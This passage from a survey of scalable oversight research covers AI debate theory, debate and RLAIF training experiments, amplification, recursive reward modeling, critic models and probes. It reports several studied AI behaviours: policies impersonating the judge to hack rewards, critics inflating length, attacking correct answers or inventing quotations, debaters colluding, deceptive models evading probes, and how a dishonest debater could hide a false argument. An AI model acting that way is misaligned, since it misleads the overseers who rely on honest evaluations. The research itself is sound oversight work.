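Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a general model in which debaters reveal facts, one at a time, to a judge with limited patience. If each debater can reveal every fact that matters, the true answer wins. If not, the winning answer can be far from the truth. For example, the debaters might be asked whether an even number of ten switches are on, where each switch is equally likely to be on or off. If they can reveal only eight switches between them, the judge's estimate stays at 50%, and both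 debaters do best by answering "fifty-fifty".

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knows which half of Alice's claim is wrong, but a real debater may not know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They had already changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, to keep debaters from changing what they meant halfway through, the rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the original statement. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

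They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians knew was not prime, although nobody knew its factors. A dishonest debater might say that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one, for any X, could use the answers to factor the number.

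Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might notice something odd about that particular argument. In the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart because both could depend on many steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error, and otherwise sees only correct steps, just as with a sound argument. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

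The two researchers also described how a dishonest debater could build such an argument. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater has either arrived at a true answer or collected enough false claims to defend a false one.

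This objection is serious because the debaters in the original theory had unlimited computing power and could always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic limits, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. In complexity terms, this shrinks the set of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random choices. They also expected the problem to affect iterated amplification, which splits up hard questions in a similar way.

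An expert's knowledge can also be hard to turn into an argument. A physicist who has seen hundreds of similar problems may know which approach will work without being able to justify each step to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano thought debate was better suited to knowledge from step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge from patterns in data.

### Two replies to the objection

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, a judge can verify any polynomial-time computation with a fixed number of human judgments. In a debate about a legal contract, for example, a person would read only a small number of sentences, regardless of the contract's length.

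In return, the debaters must be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. An honest opponent can then point to the faulty step. For a large program, the first debater would have to explain how and why every part of the code works. This requirement removes one of the main attractions of debate, which is that models can examine a small part of an argument too large to write down.

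In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to keep this advantage by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither player can find a flaw, Bob wins.

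In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50% without knowing which was false. Alice would then have to show that one of his estimates was wrong, which she could not do if she had chosen X so that nobody could tell which claim was false. More generally, without using much more computation than Alice, Bob can find probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth.

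The paper proves two guarantees:

- An honest prover wins against any estimator if she can divide her claim into solvable parts in a stable way.
- An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with a comparable amount of computation, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be true, is unstable. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance. At 99.9% per step, that falls to 37%. People cannot estimate probabilities that precisely, so the rules reject such arguments even when they are correct. This makes debate less useful but avoids approving false claims. Nobody knows how many important true claims have a stable argument that a model could find.

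The first version of the proof contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 revision includes the fix. There is also some evidence that the rules are hard to use in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implemented the rules with language models and reinforcement learning on long reading tasks. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

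### Why experiments with judges disagreed

The first experiments with language tested whether debates help a judge, without training anyone to debate. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In one version, which Julian Michael describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they can show the judge verified quotations from it. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, because the judge hears only from the model seeking approval.

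*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the results of debate experiments were inconsistent. Parrish and colleagues (2022) used human debaters and found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) got positive results with language models when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate without this advantage and got more mixed results.

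In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say the results probably differ partly because some experiments hid the passage from the judge. Debate helps less when the judge can see the passage, so part of the benefit in those experiments probably came from debaters finding relevant quotations. Finding quotations is useful, but it does not show that debate helps a judge follow reasoning that would otherwise be too difficult. Kenton's 2024 study came closer to testing this, since it covered mathematics, programming and logic.

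The other reason is that researchers in many experiments told models which answer to defend. A consultant assigned an answer it would not have chosen may mislead the judge more than an ordinary model would, which would make debate look better by comparison. Irving and his co-authors had wanted debaters to choose their own answers, partly to avoid training models to deceive.

### Training models to debate

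The original proposal was to train models with debate, but early attempts had little success. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described one project that did not significantly improve evaluators' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, using reading questions about texts hidden from the judge. Both projects assigned the debaters' positions, so neither tested whether training with debate leads a model to give better answers of its own.

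Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. They used competition mathematics, where they could check the answers, but kept the correct ones out of debate training. The policy was a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed unchanged throughout. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that score and soon exceeded it.

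One copy of the policy, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, wrote a critique of it. Both could reason privately before answering. The judge read the solution and the critique and decided eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. If it approved her answer six of the eight times, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Training updated the same model in both roles.

The researchers compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human rater. For RLAIF, the same judge saw only Alice's solution. They also trained a model on the correct answers to estimate the best result they could expect.

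| Training signal | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution (RLAIF) | 72.6% | Accuracy declines |
| Judge also sees a critique (debate) | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points), a measure called performance gap recovered. The improvement at the peak is small and matters less than what happened afterwards. Under RLAIF, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as in the earlier experiments on overoptimization. A developer who cannot see where accuracy starts to fall is much safer with a method that stays near its peak.

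RLAIF led to blatant reward hacking. Alice began writing comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these comments, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did. The judge's explanations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice did not learn these tricks, although she still skipped steps and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

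Bob's behavior was less reassuring. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques became much longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favored long responses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalizing critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but these limits can also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

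Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob, who critiques Alice's answers, does not have to be honest, because developers would release only the policy that writes Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defense attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. Their argument is reasonable as long as false critiques do not stop the judge from rewarding correct answers. Even then, the same network plays both Alice and Bob, so it also learns to write misleading critiques.

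Two further experiments tested how robust the method is. In one, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Debate still helped, and giving Alice a rebuttal helped more, although Bob routinely invented quotations and both players resorted to capital letters. In the other, they told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to nearly its usual peak. But an instruction in a prompt is much easier to remove than a goal the model has learned.

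The study is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, but it is limited. It compared four debate runs with three RLAIF runs, and only one run used the correct answers, so the 45% figure is uncertain. The researchers also warn that their statistical method overstates the certainty that debate was better. Mathematics also has clear right answers, which the tasks that most need better oversight often lack.

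### When a critic helps the judge

In similar experiments earlier in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that the critic exploited the judge. They trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Its solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

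Kenton and colleagues suggest that task difficulty may explain the difference. The model in the other study could already solve nearly all the problems, so the researchers limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. In the DeepMind study, both players still had mathematics to learn. But the critic exploited the judge there too before the team introduced word limits, so easy problems are probably not the whole explanation. In both studies, the critic gained whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one.

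It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice performed similarly to RLAIF or worse. But Gould and colleagues (2026) found that improving the critic added little when they replaced training with a method that takes less compute, generating many candidate responses and selecting the best. If an untrained critic works nearly as well, developers could leave the critic untrained and avoid much of the risk that it learns to manipulate the judge.

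Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge, without training either. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The researchers scored the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
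| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

Debate helped in the three critic-judge pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Judges in these pairs approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Approving wrong solutions is the error that matters most in training because it rewards the policy for being wrong. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without verifying it.

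This explanation is still a hypothesis, because there were only five pairs and the successful ones were also the most capable. After adding mathematics problems in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) described the condition in *When does debate help a weak judge?* as a minimum level of ability in the judge. That would limit debate's use for overseeing much more capable models, because a large gap between debater and judge is useful only if the judge can still check the critic's claims.

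Engels and colleagues measured the effect of this gap in a 2025 study of scaling laws for oversight. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, the study used four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, finding hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. The researchers used Elo ratings to measure how much stronger the overseen model was than its overseer, then estimated the success of nested oversight, in which trusted models help oversee successively stronger ones. At a given rating gap, debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but success fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

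Debate also requires both models to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting debate training before models are likely to do this. Debate may help prevent models from developing misaligned goals, but it is much less reliable for controlling a model that already has them.

### Whether models can learn from debates

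Most theoretical results show that an honest debater has a winning strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that training will not necessarily find it. They modeled debate as a learning problem in which the debaters start without knowing how the judge decides. In each round, the debaters receive a new question, propose an answer, argue about it and learn the judge's verdict, but they never see the correct answer.

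A proof shows that, in some cases, models that argue against each other cannot learn the right answers, whereas models that cooperate can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating models choose arguments that reveal how the judge decides, while opponents may choose arguments that win without revealing anything useful. Cooperation is still not a safe replacement for debate, because the theory assumes that cooperating models share the goal of finding the correct answer, and oversight is supposed to establish whether real models have that goal.

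Each mistake by the judge can also lead to many by the learner. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k if the judge is wrong k times. If d is 10 and k is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answer after each guess, 100 wrong labels would add only on the order of 100 mistakes.

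These are worst-case results, and the experiments on mathematics show that models can learn from debates when the judge makes mistakes. The experiments do not show how many mistakes training can tolerate on tasks without clear answers, where the judge is likely to make more mistakes and developers would find them harder to notice.

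## Amplification and recursive reward modeling

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling give the overseer cooperative assistants, whereas a debate judge listens to two competing models. The assistants are copies or earlier versions of the model that the overseer is training.

Amplification uses this help to produce answers for the model to learn from, while recursive reward modeling uses it to help a person evaluate the model's answers. Suppose a city wants to know which of two transit plans is better. In amplification, a person asks copies of the model about costs, ridership and risks and writes an answer based on their replies. The model then learns to give that answer by itself. In recursive reward modeling, the model writes its own recommendation first. Assistants check its cost estimates and look for risks it missed, and the person uses their reports to judge the recommendation.

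### How amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described a loop for training a model to answer questions. With H for the person and X for the model, it has four parts:

1. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions, and combines X's replies into an answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate the way H picks subquestions and combines replies.
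3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly, without any subquestions.

All four run at the same time. X starts out replying at random, so at first H can only answer questions that need no help. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can rely on it for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, and X then learns to answer the harder questions too. The standard for a good answer comes entirely from how H combines X's replies, with no outside score.

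*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Christiano hoped that a person with several copies of the model would always be smarter than the single copy being trained, and that each round would preserve alignment.

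If training worked perfectly, X would end up giving exactly the answers that H gives with X's help. Christiano called this ideal HCH, for "humans consulting HCH":

HCH(Q) = the answer H gives to Q when H can put any subquestion to HCH

The definition refers to itself, so it is easier to picture as a tree cut off at some depth. People at the bottom answer alone, people one level up can consult them, and so on. With five subquestions per person and ten levels of delegation, one answer would require about 12 million copies of the same person. Training never has to build this tree, because X has already learned the answers from the levels below. In the 2018 experiments, an amplified answer took only 3 to 10 calls to X.

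HCH separates two problems. The first is whether such a crowd would give good answers, since each copy sees only its own question and the replies to it. The second is whether the trained model, X, would match the crowd. X learns the crowd's answers but not necessarily its reasoning, and Christiano and colleagues expected it to find its own methods, which could be far more efficient than solving each piece separately. The drawback is that a person cannot read the steps inside X as they could read those in the tree.

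### The algorithmic experiments of 2018

The first test used five problems with known answers. A short program played the part of H.

| Task | How H splits a question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times | Apply it half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Find the values of those variables | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs matching a pattern | Fill in one blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
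| Find the label of the group a point belongs to | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then the remaining distance | 24,000 |

Suppose the question is where an item lands after 13 shuffles. H asks X where it lands after 6, then asks where an item in that position lands after 6 more, and looks up the last shuffle directly. H can handle 2 or 3 shuffles without help, so X learns those first. X can then help with 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and eventually 63.

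X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the thousands of calls to H in the table and no correct answers to the full questions. This supports the claim that learning how to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it.

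The experiments show that the loop can be stable without an outside score. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, because the program already contained a correct way to split each experimental task.

### The recursion in reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* starts with an agent, A₁, that a person can train by ordinary RLHF. A₁ then helps the person evaluate a more capable agent, A₂, which helps with A₃, and so on. Leike and his co-authors gave the example of training a model to write fantasy novels, which are slow and expensive to judge. With some details filled in, it could work like this:

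1. People compare short pieces of work that they can judge unaided, such as two summaries of a chapter, two lists of factual inconsistencies or two comments on the style of a page. RLHF on these comparisons trains the assistants, A₁.
2. The novelist model, A₂, writes two drafts. The assistants reduce each plot to a page, list contradictions, and mark passages where the prose drags.
3. The person reads the reports, checks some of them against the drafts, and picks the better novel.
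4. RLHF on many such choices trains A₂, which can later help people judge something harder still, such as a long series.

The recursion works only if each assistant's job is simpler and narrower than the job it helps evaluate, and if the checks cover everything that matters. If no assistant looks at the ending, for instance, training may change endings in any way. Leike and his co-authors suggested having one agent propose a list of checks and another look for omissions.

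The researchers who proposed recursive reward modeling called it an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation. Christiano and his co-authors had already suggested that a person working with AI assistants could define a reward instead of writing answers for a model to copy. Using a reward can be more practical because judging a finished novel, for example, can be much easier than writing one, even with help.

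### Summarizing whole books

The first large test on a natural task combined both ideas. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels averaging more than 100,000 words. Leike and Christiano managed the team. A fixed program cut each book into sections, and the model summarized every section, then groups of those summaries, until one summary remained. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level. They saw only the text the model had received for that step, so they never had to read the book. The team estimated that collecting data from people who had read whole books would cost more than 50 times as much per example.

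The researchers evaluated the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were still much worse than those written by people, and they often read like a list of events.

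For the largest model, RLHF clearly beat training on written examples alone. Training on all levels of the tree was more disappointing. A model trained only on the first group of sections and the summary combining them did about as well, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

### Models that criticize answers

A critique is a simpler form of assistance than a tree of summaries, because the person still makes the final judgment about the whole answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries. They then asked people to find as many flaws as possible in a summary, and showed half of them eight critiques from the model.

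Reviewers with this help found about 50% more flaws. When a summary contained a deliberately planted flaw, they found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, nearly the same as the 73% for unassisted ones.

The researchers also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, so models could still detect some flaws that they didn't explain to the person they were helping.

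OpenAI later tried the idea on the data used to train ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reviews code. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of each program, and the known bugs made it easier to see which critiques had missed one.

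CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as the model alone and made fewer false claims.

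The team then ran the critic on answers of all kinds that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique found a serious flaw 24% of the time. Second contractors without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. Part of this difference may come from the critic's selection of answers rather than its explanations.

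McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews lead to a better model. They did not test this because training two versions of the model to compare would have cost too much. They noted that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings that the model would then learn to exploit. They described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling and did not know when a second step would be worthwhile.

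### Sandwiching

These experiments needed tasks that evaluators found hard but researchers could still score. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra had proposed a general way to find them, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. The non-experts represent everyone who will one day supervise a model that outperforms all experts.

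Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants, who could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter model, answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about QuALITY stories that they had only five minutes to read.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
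| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Several participants came up with a kind of decomposition on their own. They asked the model for individual facts and definitions before the main question, or restarted the conversation to ask about each answer choice separately.

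The gains are large, but the study used only 100 questions per condition and four people per task. The researchers dropped the best participant from each group of five because that person outperformed the model without help. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which is impossible when supervising a model on questions nobody can answer yet. Even when the group reported the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the MMLU questions and 12% of the QuALITY questions.

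### Christiano's misjudgment of scale

In 2023, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a smaller member of the GPT-3 family. They turned out to need models about 100 times larger.

He linked the mistake to what he considered the strongest argument that his RLHF work had made little difference. Most of the planned follow-up work had gone badly with GPT-3 and seemed to succeed only with later models, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models.

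The critique experiments fit this account. When Saunders and colleagues asked models to improve their own summaries using critiques, large models succeeded and small ones gained almost nothing. Early failures with small models are therefore weak evidence against amplification. But scale alone does not guarantee amplification's two main assumptions, that hard judgments can be split into easy ones and that small errors stay small.

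### Tasks that resist splitting

Factored cognition is the idea that separate workers can solve a hard problem in small pieces, without any of them seeing the whole. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that even a small gain is useful, since if ten copies of a model do even 10% better than one, their joint answer is still worth learning from. Human organizations do things no individual could, even though careers and office politics distract their members. Copies of a model don't have these distractions, and they can work one after another.

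Summarizing a novel passage by passage can lose meaning that depends on context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up through many small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to include in a summary. They thought a model that learned how to split each book might do better than a fixed program, but would not solve every such case.

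*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, using 191 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence in its overall answer. The model split each question into parts, answered them and flagged the parts where its confidence was below 80%. People answered the flagged parts, and the model combined all the answers.

This raised accuracy, compared with people working unaided, by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required searching, 25 on long stories, and 18 on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It made no difference on three sets of questions about whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers suspect that the model split up the topic of each conversation but didn't address whether the speaker was trying to deceive.

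The numbers are rough because each of the three successful datasets contributed at most about 30 questions. The failure also involved one model's way of splitting questions, and a better set of subquestions might have worked. Still, looking things up one at a time can work for facts but may miss deception, which may show only in how statements fit together. Detecting deception is one of the main things alignment researchers want oversight to do.

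### How errors build up

Small errors multiply in a tree of questions, as they do in a long debate argument. If every question splits in two for five rounds, the tree has 63 questions including the original. If each answer is right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, the final answer is right about 53% of the time (0.99⁶³).

An overseer can limit this buildup of errors by asking three copies each question and taking the majority answer. If the copies err independently, an error rate of 1% per step falls to about 0.03%, and the final answer is right 98% of the time. But copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, which voting cannot remove. Leike and his co-authors listed error accumulation as an important open question and suggested using several different agents or training agents to look for mistakes.

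Some errors accumulated in the early experiments. In the 2018 tasks, accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of splitting, even though the program returned a question mark when the replies contradicted each other. Summaries of whole books received much lower ratings than any of the individual steps. The raters had judged each step only against its immediate input, so an accurate summary of a mistaken summary could earn a high reward.

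One proposed solution is to judge the criticism instead of the work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether critiquing a critique is easier than writing one. When people judged other people's work on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 66% for first attempts to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% at the next level. Much of the gain came from extra effort, since a majority vote among first attempts reached 86% with the same total effort. When people judged AI models' work, the third level of critique did not help. In three comparisons, accuracy fell from 56% to 55%, 70% to 66% and 67% to 64%, although these drops are too small to mean much.

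Assistance can also pass the assistant's errors on to the person. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans, deception and factual claims. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each task and filled in the parts it was confident about. Groups of three raters were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it.

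This small gain was the net result of two larger changes. On the 63% of items that Gemini got right by itself, the raters' accuracy rose by 11.5 points, which added about 7.3 points to overall accuracy. On the rest, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, which took away 5.3. Raters with assistance therefore corrected fewer of Gemini's mistakes, although correcting mistakes is the reason for having a human overseer. On one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers. The study compared conditions but did not establish that the assistance caused the differences. Still, the pattern suggests that overall accuracy, which Bowman and colleagues measured, is a poor guide to how well people catch errors.

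Trained critics can have a similar weakness. In *Critique-RL* (2025), one model answers questions and a second gives it feedback. Rewarding the critic when its feedback improved the answers made it more helpful but barely improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and training sometimes collapsed. The researchers solved this with a two-stage method that trains both abilities. An evaluator in recursive reward modeling mainly needs the ability to judge correctness, because a person has to know whether an answer deserves a reward before considering how to improve it.

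A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticizes. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that filtered critiques from weaker models improved a stronger one on reasoning and alignment tests, and that the gains continued over successive rounds of training. It argues that a weak supervisor can point out a useful flaw without being able to solve the task or judge the whole answer. But the filtering is essential, and on tasks that nobody can check, someone still has to decide which critiques are useful.

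## Whether the oversight methods extend RLHF or break with it

An oversight method extends RLHF if it still trains a model on costly judgments of its behavior but improves the evaluator. It breaks with RLHF if developers base their confidence in the model on something other than evaluated behavior, such as evidence about the computation inside the network. The distinction matters because a flaw in training on evaluations would affect every extension, however good its evaluator became.

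### The case for extension

Recursive reward modeling, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes it, is RLHF with assistants that help people give the feedback. Debate changes RLHF only slightly more. In Google DeepMind's experiments, it differed from RLAIF mainly in that the judge also read a critique.

Imitative amplification is harder to classify as an extension of RLHF, because the model learns by copying answers and nobody scores the answers it produces. It is an extension only if demonstrations count as a kind of evaluation. The version of amplification that uses rewards is an extension either way.

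The history also suggests that the oversight methods extend RLHF, since neither Christiano nor Irving turned to oversight because RLHF had disappointed him. Christiano was worried about RLHF two years before the first paper on it, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and Irving already intended to go beyond RLHF when he joined OpenAI.

The later methods required efficient use of human feedback, since they also learn from judgments that take a lot of effort to produce. The 2017 team presented its result as a reduction in "the cost of human oversight". In an earlier Arbital essay, Christiano wanted feedback to be efficient partly because he generally preferred training methods with more human involvement. He also thought that much existing alignment research would matter only if RLHF needed too much data, so building it would help researchers decide which problems to work on.

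Part of this account dates from 2023, when Christiano was defending RLHF against critics who thought it had mainly made AI more profitable. But the order of publication supports him. Papers on debate and recursive reward modeling appeared in 2018, a year before OpenAI published its first RLHF results on language models.

### Model judges, reporters and probes

The distinction is harder to apply when a model replaces the human judge or when developers use information from inside the network. For example, developers can use a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They might use a probe to try to detect whether a model treats its own statement as false.

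| Method | What the evaluator examines | Use in training | Extension or break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a model as judge | Answers and arguments | Supplies the reward | Extension |
| Reporter trained to reveal a model's knowledge | The reporter's answers | Trains the reporter | Depends on what makes the reporter honest |
| Probe read only after training | Activations | None | Break |
| Probe used as reward | Activations | Supplies the reward | Mixed |

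Debate with a model as judge still extends RLHF, because the policy learns from judgments of its outputs. Judging now takes computing time instead of human labor. However, human standards reach the policy only through the judge's training, and the judge may miss the same errors as the debaters.

A reporter is a component that answers questions about the information another model holds. If people train it by rewarding the answers that look right to them, the training is another form of RLHF, and the reporter may learn to repeat what people already believe. The method breaks with RLHF only if something besides human approval favors honest answers. Christiano has described a design in which the reporter shares a network with the model it reports on. Training could then produce a reporter that gives the information the model already holds, and would produce a different one only if that scored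 better. But when evaluators are mistaken, a reporter that agrees with them can score better.

Reading a probe only after training is the clearest break with RLHF, because nothing in training rewarded the model for evading the probe. Human judgment still plays a part, since people usually supply the labeled examples the probe learns from, but those can be easy cases with known answers.

Developers who discard any model the probe flags and train another are already using the probe to select models. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and the probe flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, 780 would pass, and 20 of those (2.6%) would be deceptive. A developer who retrains until a model passes has the same 2.6% risk of ending up with a deceptive one, provided that the runs are independent and the probe's error rates stay the same.

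Using the probe as a reward undermines the second condition. Each training step can move the network towards deception that the probe misses, so the share the probe catches may fall well below 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described this problem in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022): "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A probe used as reward therefore breaks with RLHF in the evidence it uses, but it keeps RLHF's weakness of optimizing a model against an imperfect measure.

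Christiano's own plans combined evidence from a model's actions with evidence from inside its network. In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky had pointed out that a test can show that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but that it is much harder to show that the program does nothing else. For instance, it might also send phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory. In response, Christiano proposed giving a smarter overseer some insight into the weaker model's internal reasoning, perhaps by sharing part of the network with a second model that explains that reasoning. This extends RLHF because the overseer still judges actions, but information from inside the network helps it judge them better.

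### The objection that the whole approach is unsound

Yudkowsky's list includes several arguments against training on evaluations of any kind:

- People make systematic errors when they rate outputs, and a model that maximizes their ratings exploits those errors.
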